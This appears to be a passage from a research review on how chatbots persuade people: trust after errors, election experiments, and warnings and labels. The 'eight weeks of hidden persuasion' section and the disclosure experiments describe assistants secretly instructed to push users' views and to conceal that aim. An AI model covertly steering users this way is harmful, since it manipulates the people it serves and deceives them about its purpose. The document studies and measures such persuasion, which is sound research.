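In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model had to argue for a wrong answer regardless of its record. After talking to the model, 67% of people who knew it had been right four times in a row gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those who knew it had been wrong four times in a row.

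Feedback protected people from the model with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more likely to believe the other model's error. That model had always been right before, which was a reason to trust it, and its error misled 67% of people who had seen its record confirmed, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

Both models argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, so the last row doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. The models differed only in their records, which participants had not been told. With roughly 50 people in each group, the gap of ten percentage points is about five people, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three. The same comparison in the second experiment produced almost identical figures.

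Participants resisted some false claims even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, models that disagreed with a participant persuaded them 81% of the time when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. But participants who had repeatedly heard wrong answers were no more suspicious of the model by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

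People sometimes followed the model even when they knew it had made errors. In the first experiment, participants who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% took its advice on the fifth question. However, participants were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance.

Some participants in the third experiment got a single line instead of a conversation, stating that a given answer was correct. This is about as certain as a written claim can be, but it persuaded only 17% of people on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. When participants got feedback, a bad record also reduced the influence of these one-line claims, from 25% to 6%. People can therefore learn to discount a source without having a conversation with it. But the researchers didn't vary how confident the models sounded,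 so the results don't show whether a confident model loses more trust after an error than a cautious one.

### People compared with models as advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone receiving advice learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across all five questions, their final answers matched the model's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures overstate persuasion because they include questions on which the adviser and participant agreed from the start.

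The fifth question is a better test because the adviser always disagreed. The model persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right, but only 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same two cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors therefore reduced the model's persuasiveness much more than the human advisers', but the model was also more persuasive to begin with.

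The human advisers weren't experts, and the researchers had told them which answer to defend. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Participants may have given them little credit for being right because their explanations were poor. Or people may expect software to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one.

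Participants trusted the model before it had a track record. When it disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. However, one of their unplanned comparisons suggests that trust can also be gained, because the model's success rate in persuading participants rose from 74% on a first question to 90% after four correct answers. That comparison used groups in which the model was equally likely to be arguing for a true or a false answer.

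### Losing influence over ten questions

Each quiz taker in Liu and colleagues' study discussed ten questions with the same persuader, so the quiz also shows how people respond to repeated errors. In an unplanned analysis, Liu and colleagues found that compliance with Claude began about 13 points above compliance with human persuaders and fell by about one point per question. At that rate, Claude's lead would shrink to about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead of human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question, while human persuaders' success did not change.

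Compliance with Claude fell mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. It dropped by 1.6 points per question there, compared with 0.5 points when Claude argued for the right answer, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. This suggests that quiz takers got better at resisting bad advice, rather than simply tiring of the model. But compliance with right answers was already close to 90%, partly because many people knew them, so growing distrust would have lowered it less.

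Liu and colleagues measured compliance after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude, but only from 60.0% to 59.1% with human persuaders. The error may not explain all of the drop, because quiz takers were not randomly assigned to notice errors, and those who did may also have known more about the later questions.

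The decline could have come partly from quiz takers growing tired of hearing the same kind of argument from Claude. When the researchers asked a newer Claude model to count repetitive features in the conversations, it found an average of 5.3 in Claude's and 3.1 in the human persuaders'.

Simply believing that the persuader was an AI probably doesn't explain the decline. About half of the people with a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, and they didn't become noticeably more resistant to the persuader's wrong answers. The group was small, though, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

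These quiz takers grew warier of a model that was sometimes wrong, while the students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback did not. One likely reason is that the quiz was easier. People who took it alone got about 70% of the answers right, compared with 49% for the students, so the quiz takers had a better chance of recognising an error. They were also paid for correct answers and had more conversations in which to notice a pattern.

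### When errors restrain a confident speaker

A record of errors is most likely to restrain a speaker when listeners learn about each error quickly, trust the source that reports it, and can tell that the speaker was responsible. The speaker must also need the listeners' trust again. Jones and colleagues point out that people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot. The results of advice can take a long time to appear or have several causes, and some political disputes never get a decisive answer.

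A listener's own knowledge can sometimes replace feedback. Across the four experiments, models arguing for the truth had almost no advantage with people who were 50% sure of their own answer. With people who were 90% sure, the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead. But confidence is a poor guide to who knows the answer. On these deliberately difficult questions, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

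Strong political views may make the problem worse, since a voter who likes a candidate may doubt a report of the candidate's error rather than the candidate. Jones and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to topics tied to people's identities.

Some political claims meet the conditions. If a candidate says the council will vote on the cap this Thursday, everyone will soon know whether it did. If a chatbot says a city introduced a cap in a particular year, the user can look it up in a minute. But the experiments on costly feedback suggest that people are less likely to check when the speaker sounds sure, and a chatbot can make dozens of such claims in one conversation. A user who checks a few and finds them correct may also be more willing to believe its forecast about rents, although looking up a date is very different from predicting a market.

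Candidates risk being publicly confronted with their failed promises, which chatbots mostly avoid. A candidate who promises a result "within a year" does so in public, so a rival can quote the promise at the next debate and reporters can repeat it to voters who missed it the first time. A chatbot's forecast usually stays in one person's chat history, and someone else who asks the same question may get a different answer. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the forecast fails, so the user's record of errors belongs to an earlier system with the same name.

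## From experiments to elections: exposure and lasting effects

A chatbot's answer reaches one user, whereas a candidate's promise can reach the whole electorate. Conversations with chatbots can change an election only if enough voters have them and some of the shift in opinion lasts until polling day. Most chatbot experiments don't test either condition, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation and ask for their views as soon as it ends.

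### What campaigns achieve

Ordinary campaigning gives a baseline for judging what chatbots might add. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments, which compare voters a campaign tried to persuade with similar voters it left alone. In US general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing group. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

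Kalla and Broockman argue that party labels and rival messages leave a campaign little to add. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard most of the arguments they will remember, and most can follow their party. If so, campaigns should persuade more easily when voters are not choosing between parties, and the pooled experiments did find effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures.

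Campaigns that contacted voters long before a general election often seemed to persuade them at first, but the effect faded before election day. The same methods usually had no effect when campaigns used them close to the vote. The main exception was a race in which one candidate held unusually unpopular positions and opponents had spent heavily on finding voters they could persuade.

These results cover only direct contact and advertising, so a candidate's policies or news coverage may still make a difference. Kalla and Broockman also had less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail, phone calls and canvassing.

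During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They compared people who watched campaign advertisements, 49 of which were tested, with a control group that watched a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements changed ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The change in voting intentions could be due to chance. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the low average doesn't seem to hide a large group of easily persuaded people.

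Everyone in those experiments watched the advertisement they were assigned, but real advertisements also have to get people's attention. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with online advertisements displayed more than 1.1 million times, and again found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The table shows how far the chatbots moved people who had favoured the opposing candidate (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026).

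| Voters and chatbot | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States, likely Trump voters, chatbot for Harris | 3.9 |
| United States, likely Harris voters, chatbot for Trump | 1.51 |
| Canada, opposition voters | about 10 |
| Poland, opposition voters | about 10 |

More than 2,300 people took part in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The US experiment took place two months before the 2024 election. Its 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of campaign advertisements in 2016 and 2020, but David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". A shift in preference also does not necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 in favour of Harris will presumably still vote for Trump.

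The researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached 10 points or more. The two American results fit Kalla and Broockman's account, since a ballot measure has no party label and most voters had probably heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump. But voters in Canada and Poland had parties to follow too, so party labels can't be the whole explanation. The countries differ in too many other ways for the experiments to establish why the effects varied.

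Chatbots persuaded more when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality, and much less when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Both results support the earlier evidence on factual claims. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning candidates. If this is also true outside the experiments, voters who hear both sides' cases from chatbots will get less reliable information from the right-leaning side.

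Chatbots' advantage over advertising is less certain than the US result suggests. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a policy was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. A chatbot may therefore do better than an advertisement in some settings and no better in others, even when everyone in the experiment talks to it. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it harder to predict the effect in a real campaign.

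### From opinions to actions

Campaigns ultimately want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

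The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. They increased the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Each figure is imprecise on its own. With 15 data points, the true correlation in the first experiment could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

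The results for the information prompt are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling models to supply facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by about as much as the others did (12 points compared with 13). In the second experiment, the same prompt was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, and one that had people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2.

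One likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A tenant who already favours a rent cap doesn't need more statistics to sign a petition, but may need someone to ask them. The number of factual claims a chatbot makes helps to explain how it changes opinions, but may therefore be a poor guide to its possible effect on turnout.

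Participants could sign a petition in a minute, straight after the conversation, whereas voting takes more effort and may come weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid people to talk to the models, and they warn that such engagement may be hard to get outside a survey.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to test what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers built them a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, a computer assigned 3,160 of the participants to three groups for the next eight weeks.

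The 1,422 people in the stealth group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, the assistant was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and only if the remark fitted naturally. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the assistant without the instruction, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

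The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic of basic income, but only a third had after five weeks. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, which created more openings. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had been in at least one conversation where basic income came up. The assistant raised the topic in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

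The assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for its assigned side. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it clearly made that argument. Arguments against basic income were harder to fit in naturally, and the assistant often began them by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

The table shows the effects of the two kinds of persuasion. The last row uses the imaginary ballot described earlier, on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

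| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on an imaginary ballot, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The hidden effect is at the edge of what the experiment could detect, since its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069. Weekly surveys gave no sign that it grew over time. On the imaginary ballot, the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment can't distinguish no effect from one large enough to decide a close vote.

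### Exposure and persuasive power

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign, and the experiment shows that this is only partly because the topic came up so rarely in the hidden campaign. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations would come entirely from that half of the group, and the effect on them would be 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

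Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, but only to about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap comes from the argument's smaller effect on the people who did encounter it.

One difference is that the sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People also answered the survey immediately after the open conversation but might have met a hidden argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on people reached by the argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This suggests that some of the effect had faded, but people in this subgroup may also differ from the rest in other ways.

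More exposure of the same kind didn't seem to make the assistant more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift any further than those of the lowest third.

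The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single open conversation shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. A pilot on the same platform tested hidden instructions on a topic that was certain to come up, because the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly told the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides. Arguing one side shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with presenting both. The two tests differ in topic and comparison group, but the pilot result suggests that hidden persuasion can work moderately well once people discuss the subject at length.

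The field experiment is therefore good evidence that a hidden instruction on one topic reaches few people and has little effect through passing remarks. It is weaker evidence about a company willing to try harder to persuade users, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. A more forceful version would probably have a larger effect but also be more noticeable. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group found the assistant slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment.

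Other limits of the study could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in ordinary use. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it comes up more naturally than most issues. Economic problems were the subject of 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A hidden campaign on a more divisive topic would probably have less effect. The researchers also paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which may have created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and they had been warned that they might see persuasive material. People may more readily trust a product they have used for years.

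### How long the effects last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect had barely faded two months later. In the three studies in the table, however, most of the effect had gone by the last follow-up.

| Study | Immediate effect | Later effect |
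|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates, Hause Lin and colleagues | 2 to 3 points | about a third of it after a month |
| Social media pilot, Velez and colleagues | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks; 0.03 after about nine weeks (could be chance) |
| UK policies, models against expert persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| UK policies, human persuaders in the same study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after five to ten months (could be chance) |

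The last two rows have the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed UK policies with models, debaters or other human persuaders, and 2,782 rated their views again. The models' remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3 points). Their lead over human persuaders in these conversations had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the experiment on gifts to Save the Children, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

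A lasting shift of 1.9 points after one conversation is still notable, because campaign contact usually achieves so little. It is also evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the policies in that study were not on a ballot, and no campaign was arguing the other side. A voter who talks to a chatbot in the spring will hear from both sides before an autumn election.

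Suppose that before a referendum on a rent cap, one voter in ten talks to a chatbot that argues for the cap. If the conversation raises these voters' support by 10 points and a third of that increase remains on polling day, average support across the electorate rises by 0.1 × 10 × ⅓, or about 0.3 points. If the conversations took place the day before the vote and none of the effect had faded, the increase would be 1 point. Either increase could matter in a very close referendum, but both are far smaller than the 10 points an experiment would report.

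### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The share of voters who have such conversations is hard to establish, but figures from before the US midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

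These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who discuss the election could be much larger. If each conversation had an independent 0.51% chance of being about the election, a user who had 50 conversations would have a 23% chance of raising it at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because some people bring up politics repeatedly and others never do. The people who bring it up are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

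Hackenburg and colleagues note that US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These campaigns can raise a subject themselves, whereas much of the hidden campaign for and against basic income failed for lack of a natural opening. But voters still have to keep replying. The conversations in which models beat the debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people are unlikely to spend that long answering an unexpected text from a campaign.

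A campaign could also try to influence the sources that a general-purpose chatbot finds when it searches the web. Velez and colleagues think this could have larger effects than they found in their experiment. It would reach people who had asked a political question themselves, so the campaign would not have to start the conversation.

When users do raise politics, models are likely to reply with some kind of argument. Poungpeth and colleagues audited simulated conversations and found that models appealed to logic in 76% of replies to questions from Reddit's politics forum. The mix of techniques varied with the subject but changed little with the simulated user's manner. In conversations about mental health, encouragement stood out most, appearing in 53% of replies compared with 20% overall.

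But nobody had assigned those models a side. A chatbot that gives one user reasons for a rent cap and another user reasons against it may influence both without changing the result of a vote. To change the result, its replies would have to favor the same side across many users, and the audit did not measure which side they favored.

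## Warnings, labels and other help for the listener

Voters know that a candidate who promises cheaper rents wants their votes, but people who ask a chatbot about rents may not know that a company or campaign has told it which side to argue. Forewarning addresses this by telling people, before a message, that it is meant to persuade them. In recent experiments, such warnings have cut a chatbot's persuasive effect by about half, while labels that only identify the writer as an AI have made little or no difference.

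### How warnings help people resist

Persuasion knowledge, a term introduced in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In marketing, *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as familiarity with common sales tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. For example, a tenant who knows that letting agents earn commission may doubt an agent who says three other people are viewing the flat today. A warning can remind people of such knowledge or supply it when they lack it.

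People who are warned about a persuasive message may use the time before it arrives to think of objections. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) includes two experiments from 1977 in which Petty and Cacioppo warned people about a message that opposed their views and had them write down their thoughts before it arrived. After the message, these people were about 0.75 standard deviations further from its position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message. Writing down their thoughts may have contributed to this backfire by helping them build a defence.

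Wood and Quinn pooled 17 other experiments that compared people who received a message with and without a warning. The table shows their main estimate and how it changed with how much reason and opportunity listeners had to think. Negative numbers mean the warning made the message less persuasive.

| Experiments | Number | Effect of the warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 17 | −0.38 |
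| Topic with immediate consequences for the listener | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic with little at stake for the listener | 6 | −0.01 |
| Distracting task between warning and message | 3 | 0.20 (could be chance) |

Warnings seem to work by making people think critically, and so to do little for those who don't care about the topic or are busy with something else. It is uncertain how much the effect differs between important and unimportant topics, because two of the six experiments were small and reported effects of more than two standard deviations when the topic was important. Warnings that stated only an intent to persuade worked about as well as those that gave the topic and position.

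The strength of the arguments made no reliable difference to how well warnings worked. Warned people may reject good and bad arguments alike, a possibility worth testing because there are too few experiments to establish this.

Wood and Quinn also found that people who were still waiting for the message tended to move towards its position, especially when they expected it to come from an expert. They seem to have done this to avoid feeling gullible if the message later persuaded them. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, and people who did receive it resisted it more if they had been warned. A warning about AI should therefore be judged by what people think after the conversation, not by how they react to the warning.

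### A short warning about language models

Orchinik and Rand tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). They warned participants that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, sometimes make honest mistakes, and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A control group had the same kind of conversation without a warning.

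In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They then answered four attitude questions and chose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

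Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (margin of error 36.8% to 59.5%). General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The margin of error extends to a loss of 2.35 points, so any effect on trust was probably small.

The 48% figure is less certain than its margin suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. These averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise (its margin runs from 0.5 to 16.3). It also includes some movement that was not persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. If much of the 8.4 points came from this drift, the warning removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

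Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model had been told to argue. Their warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. That difference is well within chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from this extra detail. The general warning's effect is still encouraging, because a school or newspaper can give such a warning without knowing a chatbot's hidden instructions.

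More detailed warnings have helped in other settings. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on retracted information after a specific warning than after a general one. But the specific warning described the mental error that people were about to make. Explaining how a one-sided list of facts can mislead might therefore help more than naming the side it supports.

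Participants in the chatbot experiments had one conversation soon after reading the warning, so the results don't show whether the protection fades or whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day. The older experiments with distracting tasks suggest that a notice shown when someone opens an account would have little effect by the time they ask about rents. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether their warning makes people better at telling accurate from misleading arguments or just harder to persuade.

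### Labels that identify an AI

A simpler measure is to label a text as written by an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

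The messages shifted support by an average of 9.7 points. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. It also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief in the label can't explain these results, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes less consistent results from other experiments. In some, people rated a source as less competent or an argument as less persuasive when they thought the source was an AI. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people can rate a message poorly and still move towards its position. In one of the experiments, people thought less of an AI adviser but were just as willing to use its advice.

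Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a statement of intent in a live chat. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three versions of a conversation with GPT-5.6 Terra. The model used the information prompt from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues to argue for one of 60 policies on which that study had found relatively strong persuasion.

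| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label or warning | 12.6 |
| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label was hard to miss. It appeared on a card that participants had to view for at least ten seconds, then in banners above and below the chat. The version that stated the chatbot's goal quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and the banners said that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion. The experiment can't show which of these details mattered most. The instruction to hide the aim may have seemed especially damning, although Orchinik and Rand found a similar reduction without mentioning concealment.

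Participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100 on average, so a warning can evidently work when people don't care strongly about the topic. They also had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation. In a real campaign, some people would presumably close the chat after reading such a warning, which would reduce the chat's reach as well as its persuasiveness.

### Why knowing the goal matters more than knowing the author

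The AI label gave participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment almost no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The survey also described every chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Even so, people who read a statement of the chatbot's goal were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, scoring 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw only the label.

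The chatbot's goal also changes what a reader can infer from a one-sided answer. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that rent caps work, then asks a chatbot about them and gets ten facts in their favour. Suppose also that a neutral chatbot would give such a list 80% of the time if caps work and 20% of the time if they don't. If the chatbot is neutral, the list should raise her estimate to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.

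A chatbot instructed to argue for caps would give the same list whether or not caps work. If she knows about the instructions, the list's one-sidedness isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. If a general warning leads her to think there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has such instructions, her estimate should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. (The 0.9 is the average of 80% and 100%, and the 0.6 is the average of 20% and 100%.) Learning that an AI wrote the list changes none of these numbers unless she already thinks AIs are biased or unreliable.

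The example ignores the content of the ten facts, which is also evidence if the facts are true. This may be why people who had read the chatbot's goal and instructions still changed their views by 6.3 points. In the election experiments, too, chatbots changed the views of people who knew the chatbots were trying to persuade them.

Disclosing the chatbot's goal led participants to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against the campaign, whereas the AI label had no such effect. A campaign therefore has little reason to disclose its chatbot's instructions voluntarily.

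### Warnings of political bias

People can also lose trust in a chatbot because they think it favours the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

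Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The researchers could present the same chatbot as left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats using only authentic facts and photographs, and a party that wanted to discredit a chatbot could do the same.

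Without a message, people moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. They moved 0.93 points after the lighter message and 0.86 after the stronger one, reductions of 23% and 28%. The share who completely abandoned their original belief fell from 34.4% without a message to 22.1% with the stronger one.

If the economists are right, these reductions show a drawback of warnings, because the messages made accurate arguments less persuasive. The messages also slightly reduced people's general trust in AI, by 0.10 standard deviations for the stronger version, and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

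Another group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and should be treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The notice had no detectable effect, possibly because it described bias as a flaw that could favor either side, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone was using the model to persuade. The experiments also differed in their topics and models, so this explanation needs a direct test. The small print under a chat window saying that AI can make mistakes probably offers little protection against persuasion.

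People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, with no sign that they dismissed the model or lost interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise found that people who had seen the chatbot's goal reported more counterarguing. Both results fit the idea that warnings lead people to think of objections, though people can do that without checking whether the objections are sound.

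### Answering false claims in advance

Prebunking gives people evidence against a particular false claim before they encounter the full claim. It draws on inoculation theory, which compares a weakened version of a misleading argument to the weakened germ in a vaccine. Unlike a general warning, prebunking gives people a reason to reject one claim without encouraging them to distrust everything a source says.

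Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested prebunking on 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o produced the material, which addressed claims either that non-citizens' votes could swing close states or that electoral rolls were full of dead and impossibly old voters. About nine in ten participants discussed it with a scripted chatbot, and the rest read an article. A control group received neutral material on other voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims.

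Prebunking reduced agreement with these claims by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the election, one to three weeks later, the difference was 0.20 points. Agreement with claims on the topic that the material hadn't covered fell by at least as much, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Voters' confidence in the national count rose by 0.16 points, but this gain was no longer detectable after the election, when Republicans' confidence had jumped because their candidate had won.

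The article and the chatbot worked about equally well, although the 624 people assigned the article were too few to detect a small difference. An article costs less and is easier for others to check, so there seems to be little reason to use a chatbot for this purpose.

Prebunking suits recurring rumours better than private conversations with a chatbot, because nobody can prepare an answer to each of the dozens of new claims it may make. The effect on claims the material hadn't covered is promising, but those claims were still about election fraud, and a lesson about electoral rolls may not help anyone judge a statistic about rents.

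The measures could also work against each other. Someone who has learned to distrust persuasive chatbots may resist a chatbot that offers accurate prebunking, just as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted accurate economic information.

### Keeping the question in view

Warnings don't help users notice that a chatbot has answered a question they didn't ask. In the debate experiments described earlier, viewers remembered the question better when it stayed on screen during the answer. A chat window could also keep the question visible, but this is a proposal, not an established remedy.

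The window would keep the user's exact question at the top of the screen while the reply scrolled beneath it. If the user asked, "Would the cap lower rents for people who move next year?", a shortened heading like "Rent caps" would also fit an answer about people who stay. If a message contained several questions, the window could list them separately. It could also highlight the sentence that answers each question, or display a notice if it found no direct answer.

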